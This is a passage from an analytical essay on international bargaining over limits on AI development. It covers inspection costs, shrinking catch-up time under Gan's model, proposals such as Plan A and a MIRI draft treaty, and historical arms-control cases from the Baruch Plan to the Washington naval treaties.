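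Leading and lagging states would have different things to hide. Inspectors might expose how far behind a lagging state is, which could encourage its rival to offer harsher terms or race for a decisive lead. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles and benefited from American fears that it had many. If a lagging state has only a few large data centres, inspections would also show its rival where to strike. For the leading state, the main danger is that inspectors learn its methods, which would speed up diffusion. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan. The lagging state may therefore want deeper inspections of the leading state than it can safely accept itself.

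*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a formal model of states competing to deploy a dangerous military technology, finds that information about rivals' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but compete harder and take more risks when they learn they are close. A lagging state could reasonably hide a large gap to keep its bargaining power, although revealing it would make the race safer.

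### When generous terms cost the leading state too much

Terms that satisfy the lagging state may take away the security that made a limit worthwhile for the leading state. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

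Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies the concession. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power and China has 8 percent. In 2040 under the plan, the United States has 35 percent and China has 20 percent, so the American advantage falls from ten times to less than two. China also gets the best algorithms, because the plan makes them public. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would be much more likely to win than it is today.

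The plan partly addresses this problem by having each country store some chips in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the two governments destroyed each other's working data centres, the old ratio of ten to one would return. But China would keep the algorithms and probably the chip technology, and Forethought doubts that either government would destroy so much of the world economy. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, a 2022 working paper, gives a more general reason for caution. In its model, two countries divide their resources between weapons and production, and the more advanced one might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology.

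How serious the objection is depends on what the leading state expects to happen without a deal. Suppose again that the limit is a common ceiling lasting ten years on average, that racing is safe, and that both states discount at 5 percent. If the limit collapses after the lagging state has caught up, the leading state has lost its lead. A leading state that expected to lose the lead within about two years anyway is only slightly worse off, since the most it will concede falls from 0.53 to 0.50, still just above the ceiling's 0.49. If it had expected to stay ahead for 20 years, the most it will concede falls from 0.45 to 0.25, and it refuses the ceiling.

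The objection is therefore much stronger against a ceiling offered by a confident leading state than against one offered by a worried one. The risk of an AI takeover also weakens it. Forethought concludes that Plan A reduces this risk much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, and supports the plan's basic logic despite the objection.

Giving a lagging state as much computing power as its rival makes inspections more expensive because it shortens the state's catch-up time. In Gan's example, this would raise the cost of deterrence to about 2.35 for each state, more than the gain of 1.5. Halving the cost per inspection would lower the total to about 1.2, and the limit could start. A leading state that grants parity in computing power therefore needs much cheaper or better monitoring in place first.

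Some concessions would not help the lagging state catch up. Gan considers a term that commits it to do as much safety research as the leading state, with inspectors checking both states. In one illustration, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a limit from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Each state then gains more from complying, and the inspections needed at the start cost 0.72 instead of 0.86. The leading state could share its safety research to help the other meet this commitment, and in the model safety knowledge does not speed up the lagging state's progress. In practice, safety and capability are harder to separate, because a method that makes a powerful system follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army.

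## Why a limit gets harder to keep as catch-up time shrinks

Inspections that protect a limit in its first month may be too slow two years later. In Gan's agreement game, both states stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips. The gap between their best systems stays the same, but a lagging state that starts a breakout in the second year has many more chips than it had on the first day, so it reaches the leading state's frozen level sooner. The response window therefore shrinks over time, which Gan calls the agreement clock.

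### How the clock runs

In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles research speed, so research speed doubles every year. A breakout launched after two years therefore starts with research four times as fast as one launched on the first day. Catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, because diffusion depends on the size of the gap and does not speed up.

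Suppose negotiators require inspectors to find any secret programme within a year, which suits the initial catch-up time of 12 months. If the lagging state breaks out at month 12 and inspectors find the programme ten months later, they have met the standard, but the lagging state overtook the leading state more than a month before the discovery.

Gan measures inspections by m, the average number of findings a month that they would produce if a secret programme existed. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). Two conditions limit m:

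- It must be high enough to deter a breakout. With Gan's payoffs this takes a 32 percent chance of timely discovery, which means that m must be at least 0.383/w.
- It must be cheap enough that both states still gain from the limit. Each pays 27m for inspections and gains 1.5 from mutual restraint, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

The two conditions meet when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of inspections that would deter a breakout exceeds the benefit of the limit.

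| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of deterrence to each state | What is left of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one state would do better to let the limit lapse. The limit does not require very fast inspections. At the start, it is enough for inspectors to find a secret programme in 31 months on average, and at month 24 they would have to find it in 15 months on average.

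Cheaper inspections extend the limit the most. At half the cost, both states can keep the limit until month 31.8, after which a new breakout could not succeed before the scheduled end of Gan's 36-month pause. At double the cost, the limit cannot start, because even on the first day deterrence costs more than either state gains. Slow responses also shorten the limit. If the leading state needs a month to restart its programme, the limit lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. The limit would also end at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months.

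If the lagging state commits to matching the leading state's level of safety research, a limit is worth more to both states and lasts until month 25.5. Each percentage point cut from the 10 percent risk of catastrophe under the limit adds about two months. The gain disappears if having to check the safety research too raises the cost of inspections by more than about 27 percent.

### Why near equals have less time

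The lagging state in the main example gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. A state that relies more on its own research catches up faster, and its catch-up time also falls faster as chips accumulate. The table keeps the lag at six months and leaves the cost of inspections unchanged.

| Progress from diffusion | Own research speed compared with the leading state's | Catch-up time at the start | Limit lasts until |
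|---|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 13 percent | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61 percent | 27 percent | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41 percent | 42 percent | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None | 71 percent | 6.0 months | Cannot start |

The row with a catch-up time of 7.6 months most closely matches China's share of high-end computing power. If China could use its chips for research as freely as the United States does, a pause that began at a six-month lag would last less than three months at this price. Cheaper inspections help less than in the main example. Even halving the cost of inspections would support a limit between states with equal computing power for only about five months, by Gan's formula.

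States with equally capable AI need a different measure, since any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. If any lead were decisive, no amount of inspection would deter a breakout. Gan asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If the lead must equal the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, equal states can keep a limit until month 12.4. If nine months of progress is enough, the limit lasts until month 5.7, and if six months is enough, the limit cannot start.

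How long the limit lasts also depends on what each state expects from a race. If the leading state would win 55 percent of control instead of half, the lagging state gains less from the limit and is more tempted to cheat, so the limit lasts only until month 10.8. If the lagging state would win 55 percent, the limit lasts until month 25.7.

### How far to trust the dates

In all of Gan's variations, the window shrinks because computing power grows. The dates are much less certain, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

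The argument depends heavily on Gan's assumption that a state loses its position once its rival passes the level at which the state froze its own development. Suppose the lagging state breaks out on the first day and the leading state waits the full 36 months before restarting. The lagging state takes the lead, but the leading state still reaches the final goal first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Catch-up time therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a state could use it to disable its rival's programme. A leading state that cared only about reaching the final goal first could ignore catch-up time in this example, though not against a rival with nearly as many chips.

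The leading state might cheat too. Gan gives the lagging state a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, it can become shorter than the leading state's, and the limit then lasts until month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

A limit can be shorter when a race is either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. Gan's simulations put the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent for a race from the start and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause, compared with 40 and 10 percent in the game. With the simulated figures, the leading state would rather keep waiting than restart after a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable and inspections don't deter a breakout. After about six months of safety research, a race is less deadly and the threat becomes believable, but by then less catch-up time remains, and the limit works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version,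 where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but a limit is worth too little to either state to justify inspections beyond the first few days.

Gan leaves discounting during the pause out of the main example. Including it would require more inspections, because a late discovery hurts an impatient cheater less. As an illustration, suppose states discount the loss from getting caught by how long inspectors take to catch them. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the limit lasts until about month 18.4 instead of 18.9. At 50 percent, it lasts until about month 13. More patient states can keep the limit longer, much as they can tolerate a longer detection lag in Fearon's model.

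The game covers only one round of decisions. Repeated renewals could help states keep the limit, because breaking it would put future cooperation at risk. False alarms, or findings that only one side can see, could undermine it.

### A five-year pause

In Plan A, the two states reach their deal in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. Without the deal, according to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The five-year pause is about three times as long as the limit in Gan's main example. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the catch-up time under Gan's equations would be about 3.5 months by month 36 and 2 months by month 48.

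Plan A, however, assumes much slower growth in computing power. Forethought quotes a supplement to the scenario in which computing power grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, compared with a factor of four in Gan's example. As an illustration, if only this growth rate changed, a rate in the middle of the range would leave a catch-up time of a little over seven months after five years, just long enough to support the limit throughout. At the top of the range, the limit would fail after about three and a half years.

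Other parts of Plan A shorten the window again because they would give China chips and algorithms, making the two states more like Gan's near equals.

Forethought makes a related argument that if the deal collapses later, AI could advance faster because more chips will have accumulated. It estimates that computing power will grow a hundredfold between about 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes that a tenfold increase makes research only about three times as fast, so catch-up time would shrink faster on the AI Futures Project's figure.

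The team behind the scenario expected this problem, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains their answer in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal failed, each state could destroy the other's data centres, which would undo the growth since signing and, in Gan's terms, reset the clock. But Forethought points out that a few days' delay in detecting cheating or acting on it might be too long, so it prefers to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Freezing computing power would stop Gan's clock, since chip growth drives it, but secret projects could copy software improvements more easily than chips.

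Declared chips are harder to misuse in secret than hidden ones, so declaring them could also slow catch-up a great deal. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the two governments could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. Suppose a lagging state could use only the other 1.5 percent for a breakout. Its research would run at about an eighth of its normal speed, and in Gan's example its catch-up time would be about 33 months instead of 12. That time would not shrink as long as the hidden stock did not grow. Alexander's figure for a project with so few chips to set off an intelligence explosion is more than a decade, but that is much harder than catching up with a rival that has stopped.

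That decade is one of Alexander's reasons for wanting to finish the work within ten or twenty years. The others are that arms treaties tend to lapse and that better chips will eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. Plan A still allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has learned to make AI reliably safe. Ending the pause at that point might be more dangerous than never having started it. The LessWrong post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* warns that a pause that achieves nothing can leave the world worse off, with the lead used up and more chips in place, although its author thinks a simple slowdown is probably still better than none.

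### How a limit ends

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has no end date. They argue that nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, so governments should prepare for a halt that could last decades. A five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a track record of solving safety problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

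The treaty's limit on training runs weakens over time because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with about a third as much computing power each year. After five years at that pace, a training run at the treaty's maximum size would be as productive as one about 240 times larger today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some AI research as well as large training runs. They considered the danger that a state could use existing chips to break out of the treaty quickly, and note that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if all chips and chip factories were shut down. They kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

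States would reach the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and share limited information, then warn each other about large training runs, and then test inspections while negotiating the limits. The limits would take effect only in the fourth stage. This order would suit a lagging state, which could keep catching up during the early stages. The tests could also make inspections cheaper before anyone depended on them. But chips would accumulate in the meantime, and the leading state would have a smaller lead to protect when the limits began.

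Review conferences would take place every three years, but any amendment would need the consensus of an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could block a relaxation. A state could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other states could still use force against it if it went on to build superintelligence. Those terms make it much less attractive to withdraw in order to break out, but they also make signing a much more serious step, especially for a lagging state that doubts whether the terms would ever bind its rival.

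Finke compares conditions for relaxing a cap on computing power. A good condition should track whether the danger has fallen, be easy to verify, leave states some freedom to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has worked in earlier treaties, but it passes whether or not AI has become safer. Companies that expected the cap to end could also spend its last months preparing to race. Progress in safety tracks the danger better but is harder to verify, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

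None of the treaties Finke examined specifies a goal that would end the treaty once met. As a compromise, Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

The two proposals set different notice periods for withdrawal because they guard against different threats. Finke suggests four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is starting to catch up. This is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The longer notice in the MIRI draft protects the remaining members from the state that leaves. A leading state worried about its shrinking response window would want its rival to give a year's notice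 but would want to give only four months' notice itself.

### A short limit or a long one

*Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models why states put end dates on treaties. In the model, states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and learn more as they live under it. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Noise, meaning ups and downs unrelated to the agreement, has the opposite effect because it makes experience harder to interpret.

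Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but countries such as Italy and West Germany resisted. The final text set a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

An AI limit would involve a lot of uncertainty, because neither state can know in advance whether a cap would hold back its rival more than itself. There would also be a lot of noise. If a lagging state's models fell further behind under the cap, it might struggle to tell whether the cause was the cap, export controls or a few bad decisions by its companies. Koremenos's argument therefore supports a renewable limit only if inspections also give both states the same information about the gap.

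A fixed term, like a review date, matters most to patient states. The table extends the earlier three-year example to other terms. It shows what share of a permanent limit's losses or gains would fall within each term if the yearly amount stayed the same.

| Yearly discount rate | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 22 percent | 53 percent |
| 50 percent | 53 percent | 92 percent | Nearly all |

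An impatient lagging state sees little difference between a five-year limit and a permanent one, so the leading state could win its consent to a long limit by offering benefits in the first year or two. Two patient states would probably argue most about length, because a leading state that fears losing its lead wants a long limit, while a lagging state that dislikes the terms wants a short one.

Short limits should also be quicker to negotiate, as in Fearon's model. In the earlier illustration of two states holding out for different shares, a state that held out for four months would lose as much as it would gain from 18 months of better terms. This advantage is smaller if both sides expect the first terms to set the pattern for every renewal, because they would then bargain over the first limit almost as hard as over a permanent one.

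Renewal also favours the lagging state. When the first term ends, that state could break out faster than when it signed, even if its models are just as far behind, so it can ask for more. A leading state that foresees this has reason to insist on a long limit or a freeze in computing power.

An elected leader who expects to leave office within a few years but wants a limit to last should prefer a long one, even though its later years count for little in the leader's own calculations. A successor can let a short limit expire but would have to withdraw openly to end a long one. A rival may see less difference between the two, because it watched the United States leave the Iran deal.

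The governments most willing to sign a long limit may also be the most tempted to break it. A state that discounts at 50 percent a year treats a five-year limit as almost permanent and might accept it for the early benefits. With Gan's payoffs and the discounting illustration above, after about 13 months it would need more inspections than the limit is worth.

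## Arms control cases: who refused, who signed and when

In past arms control cases, states that were behind in a weapon had to decide whether to accept a limit on it. The bargaining arguments suggest that a lagging state will refuse while it expects to catch up soon, and will sign once it has caught up or if it fears that a race would leave it further behind. It is harder to predict how a state's patience affects its decision.

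Four cases test these predictions. They concern atomic bombs, nuclear tests, battleships and missile defences. They are easier to judge than AI in one respect, because a state has either tested a bomb or not, and governments could count each other's battleships.

### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build one, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a study of cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Spies inside the American project helped Soviet scientists, who copied an American design for their first bomb.

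Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented his plan on 14 June. An international authority would control atomic energy, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. According to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, Baruch promised "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and only then consider how to enforce the ban, as Smith (1946) reported in a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow.

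Each proposal would have left the other side exposed during the transition. Baruch's plan would have sent inspectors into Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists had stopped work. Baruch's plan would also have preserved the American lead in knowledge, since only American scientists had built a bomb and could do it again.

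American officials disagreed about how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, thought it might take twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science, had estimated three or four. In October 1946 Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one. If American leaders believed Groves, they had little reason to offer better terms, and a Soviet government that expected its own bomb within a few years had little reason to accept the existing ones.

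The cables show Stalin and Molotov thinking mostly about tactics. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject any verification. Within weeks Molotov proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet offer, and Stalin approved. The Wilson Center cautions that their attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny Washington any political gains from its atomic monopoly, and offering an alternative that looked reasonable helped him do that.

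Stalin's decision to pay for a bomb programme in a country ruined by war is poor evidence about his time horizon. It looks patient, but a ruler who feared an American attack within five years would have done the same.

On 31 December 1946 the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had failed by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Late in 1948 the Soviet Union also opposed quotas for atomic production, arguing that they were useless unless states banned atomic weapons.

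Stalin's refusal is consistent with his expecting to catch up, but he might have refused even if he had expected to wait twenty years for a bomb. Gromyko concluded four decades later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and that Stalin understood that President Truman would not give up his either. This commitment problem would have blocked a deal however long the two sides expected the Soviet Union to take to catch up. Inspections would also have opened a closed country to its main rival, the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States had its own reason to hold back, because its army was shrinking quickly and it saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

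### Holding out in the 1950s

After 1949 the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and better means of delivering them. Fearon reads the arms talks of the next decade as part of a wider contest over the terms for ending the arms race. As the leading state, the United States was now the side with a reason to wait.

In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet bloc could not "indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He argued that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which it should not give up without getting much in return. Fearon treats the memo as a clear statement of war-of-attrition reasoning, since Dulles knew that the race was expensive but expected the other side to give way first. Dulles did not believe that the Soviet Union could keep up, so he saw little reason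 to settle, as theory predicts for a leading state. When the United States proposed "Open Skies", a scheme for mutual aerial inspection, at that year's Geneva summit, Dulles supported it mainly to relieve public and allied pressure for arms control.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the same talks and concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could imagine, which would mean there was no deal to bargain over. He accepts that Eisenhower and Dulles found the race costly, but argues that the military chiefs did not and that they could block concessions. Fearon replies that the chiefs had no formal veto over the president, though they could testify against a treaty in Congress. Dulles's memo supports Fearon's account of Dulles, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the government.

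Poor monitoring also made arms control agreements harder to reach. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the inspectors to spy. Nikita Khrushchev said of inspectors to the American envoy Averell Harriman that you cannot stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese. Fearon accepts that the monitoring problem probably prevented serious bargaining over some limits.

He also thinks both governments had long horizons, since neither worried that the other was too impatient or unstable to keep a deal, and both expected to face each other for a long time. They then went more than a decade without an agreement, as his model predicts for patient rivals. But the delay would also be expected because neither side could check the other's compliance.

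### China, France and the test bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Americans and Soviets had spent six years discussing a complete ban but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow or how to conduct them. A partial ban avoided the problem, because each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory and respond with tests of its own.

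The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would have held China back more than the three nuclear powers that signed it, because China had not yet tested a bomb. A new nuclear power learns most easily from tests above ground, while an established one can continue testing underground. China called the treaty a fraud and proposed a total ban on nuclear weapons instead, much as Gromyko had in 1946. It tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the signing. France, which had first tested in 1960, also stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

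China's refusal is a stronger case for expected catch-up than the Soviet refusal in 1946, because China was so close to having the bomb. But there are other possible explanations. Beijing had quarrelled with Moscow, which had withdrawn its help with the bomb, and was unlikely to sign a treaty that Moscow and Washington had negotiated without it. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), Beijing said it built the weapons because of the threat of war, including nuclear war. A government that felt so threatened might have refused even if its first test had been ten years away.

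By the 1990s China had what that statement calls a "capable and effective" nuclear force for self-defence, and it no longer opposed a test ban. In October 1993 it promised to work for a comprehensive treaty by 1996, but it continued testing in the meantime.

| Date in 1996 | What China did |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Tested a bomb of roughly 20 to 80 kilotons and said it would test once more |
| 29 July | Carried out its 45th and last test, of roughly 1 to 5 kilotons |
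| 30 July | Began a moratorium |
| 24 September | Signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened |

The yields and the count come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive. China had insisted that it would test until the treaty came into effect and that "peaceful" nuclear explosions should stay legal, but The Independent reported in June that China had dropped both demands. On the day of the last test, negotiators in Geneva were still looking for a text that China and India would accept, according to *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests* (Poole, 1996). China therefore stopped testing before it knew the final terms, which suggests that its weapons programme had got what it needed from testing.

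France followed a similar sequence. It had suspended testing in 1992, but in 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a final series to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped for good and signed the treaty that September. The United States and Russia, which had tested far more often, had already stopped.

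France and China had not caught up with the United States when they signed. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, France about 210 and China 45. A state may therefore sign once it has reached its own target, even if it is far behind its rivals. China's target was a force large enough to deter an attack, which required far fewer weapons than matching the American arsenal. It is much less clear whether any government has a comparable target for AI, a level at which it would consider itself safe.

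China promised in 1993 to conclude a test ban treaty by 1996 and kept its promise, which might indicate a long time horizon. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from CISAC, Stanford's arms control centre, attributes China's decision to the government's main priority, economic development, which required peaceful surroundings. That might also indicate a long time horizon. But 1996 was also the target that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty set in 1995, and it gave China's weapons laboratories a deadline to work towards. China's signature in 1996 is therefore consistent with patience, outside pressure or a completed test programme.

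Reputation also mattered. China was the last of the five declared nuclear powers to stop testing, and it said its moratorium was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. The White House welcomed the moratorium the same day in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996). According to CISAC, the moratorium was also meant partly to convince others that China would sign. CISAC's report praises China's conduct throughout, so its account of China's motives calls for some caution.

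China was behind the United States in nuclear weapons but ahead of India. A test ban without India would have preserved China's lag behind the United States while leaving India free to test and catch up. China therefore insisted that the treaty enter into force only after every state able to test a bomb had joined, which it assumed meant the five declared powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. India refused to join and tested bombs in 1998, and the treaty did not enter into force. By signing, China gained a reputation for accepting a ban while taking on much weaker obligations than the treaty would have imposed once in force.

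### Japan and the naval ratio

After the First World War the United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers, a lighter and faster type of big-gun ship. Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight of each. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had designed this plan, told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that in a naval race with the United States "we are simply not up to it", as the historian Sadao Asada recounts in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

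At the Washington Conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed deep cuts and a ratio of 10:10:6 in battleships and battle cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60, because Japanese planners had learned that the American navy wanted an advantage of at least three to two before sending its main fleet across the Pacific. At 60 percent, Japan would face an American advantage of 1.67 to 1, compared with 1.43 to 1 at 70 percent. Under the final tonnage limits, the difference between 60 and 70 percent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

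Katō Tomosaburō accepted a 60 percent ratio on condition that the powers stopped fortifying their Pacific bases, including the American ones in the Philippines and Guam. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this demand was meant to make up for the lower ratio, since a fleet without well-defended bases would find it harder to fight near Japan. This is an early example of a leading state winning a lagging state's consent by accepting a restriction on something other than the weapon in dispute. Katō also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

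His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation), drew the opposite conclusion from the same industrial gap. He argued that because the United States could turn its factories over to warships once fighting began, Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime and an early, decisive battle. He also thought a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, and that 70 percent was already a concession. He secretly telegraphed his objections to Tokyo, but the minister had already secured the government's approval. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, witnesses saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned, war with America had begun.

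Fear of falling further behind explains Japan's signature better than it explains any other in the four cases. Katō Tomosaburō did not expect Japan to catch up, and a race would have widened the gap and strained the budget during a recession. In 1928 a navy committee still judged the treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it kept two much richer rivals to a fixed ratio.

Katō Tomosaburō's fear may not have been justified. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American programme, so Japan might have ended up above 60 percent without a treaty. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has suggested that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have stopped the building anyway. John Maurer, a contributor to the Goldstein and Maurer volume, replies that attempts at a naval agreement had failed in 1919 and that all three powers seemed ready for a major building programme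 in early 1921. Katō acted on what he believed would happen, so his fear can explain the signature even if Berkowitz is right.

Britain signed while it was still ahead but expected to lose its lead. It had cancelled three large warships after the war in the hope that the Americans would slow down too, but they kept building. By the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to match American building if it could not get an agreement. Maurer shows that the prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared the expense and a repeat of the pre-1914 naval rivalry with Germany. The treaty gave Britain equality with the United States, which was better than the third place the Admiralty had feared.

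The two Katōs also had different time horizons. The minister thought the essence of national defence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. The vice-admiral thought war was unavoidable and would come soon, and in 1923 the official defence policy adopted his view that a clash was inevitable. Someone who expects an early war has less use for a limit that saves money over twenty years. This difference in expected timing does not show that one man was more patient than the other. Their jobs may also explain the disagreement. The minister had sat in the cabinet since 1915 and dealt with budgets, while the vice-admiral represented the officers who would have to fight.

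After Katō Tomosaburō died in August 1923, opponents of limits gained ground in the Japanese navy. At Geneva in 1927, Japanese and British negotiators worked out a compromise that would have given Japan 68.7 percent of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined. Navy leaders in Tokyo rejected it because it fell short of 70 percent. The conference then collapsed because the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers, before the Japanese and Americans had to settle their own dispute.

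At the London conference of 1930, Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, pointed out that Japan already had 74 percent of American strength in the smaller warships under negotiation and more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers. In 1922 a ratio had protected Japan from a rival that was building faster, but now it would hold Japan below the strength it had already reached. Japan's civilian negotiators nevertheless accepted about 70 percent overall and 60 percent in heavy cruisers, with an American promise to delay three of the cruisers so that Japan's actual ratio stayed above 70 percent until 1936. They also accepted equality in submarines, at 52,700 tons instead of the 78,000 that Japan's navy wanted.

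Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed the London Naval Treaty through to save money and keep good relations with Britain and America. Katō Kanji tried to appeal to the emperor against it, and the navy claimed that signing it had violated the emperor's right of supreme command, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. In November 1930 a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. The Supreme Military Council had already declared that it opposed extending the treaty beyond 1936.

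Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. In the diplomatic note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, it called for an end to the ratio system. Japan wanted a common upper limit for all navies, and its ambassador offered to scrap half the Japanese fleet to get one, according to *Naval Treaty Denounced* on Papers Past. A lagging state should like a common ceiling best, and a leading state should like it least. The United States refused it in January 1936 in a statement by its delegate, Norman Davis (Davis 1936). According to an American government account on ibiblio, the change would have turned the 5:5:3 ratio into 3:3:3 or 5:5:5, and equal navies would not make countries with different needs equally secure.

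Expected catch-up explains only part of Japan's exit from the naval treaties. The United States had not built up to its treaty limits, so its actual lead over Japan was smaller than the treaty ratio allowed. In 1934 Japan's navy began designing giant battleships, hoping that better ships would overcome American numbers. But few Japanese officers thought Japan could outbuild the United States for long. In 1941 planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American one to about 30 percent by 1944, and this forecast helped persuade them to attack while they could.

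Domestic politics and prestige explain the timing at least as well. Ōsumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936, forced out senior officers who supported the treaties. *Return to great power competition* describes how the navy also tried, from mid-1933, to regain control of the public debate. A Japanese statement in late 1934, reported on Papers Past, gave prestige as one reason to reject the ratio. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 had also set it against the powers whose cooperation the treaties relied on. The officers who took Japan out in 1934 had opposed the ratio since 1922, when the gap looked different. So a change in who controlled the navy explains the exit better than a change in what its leaders believed about catching up.

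### The Soviet Union and missile defence

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on their strategic offensive and defensive weapons, according to Russian Life (2007). The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet Union did not take up the offer and kept building.

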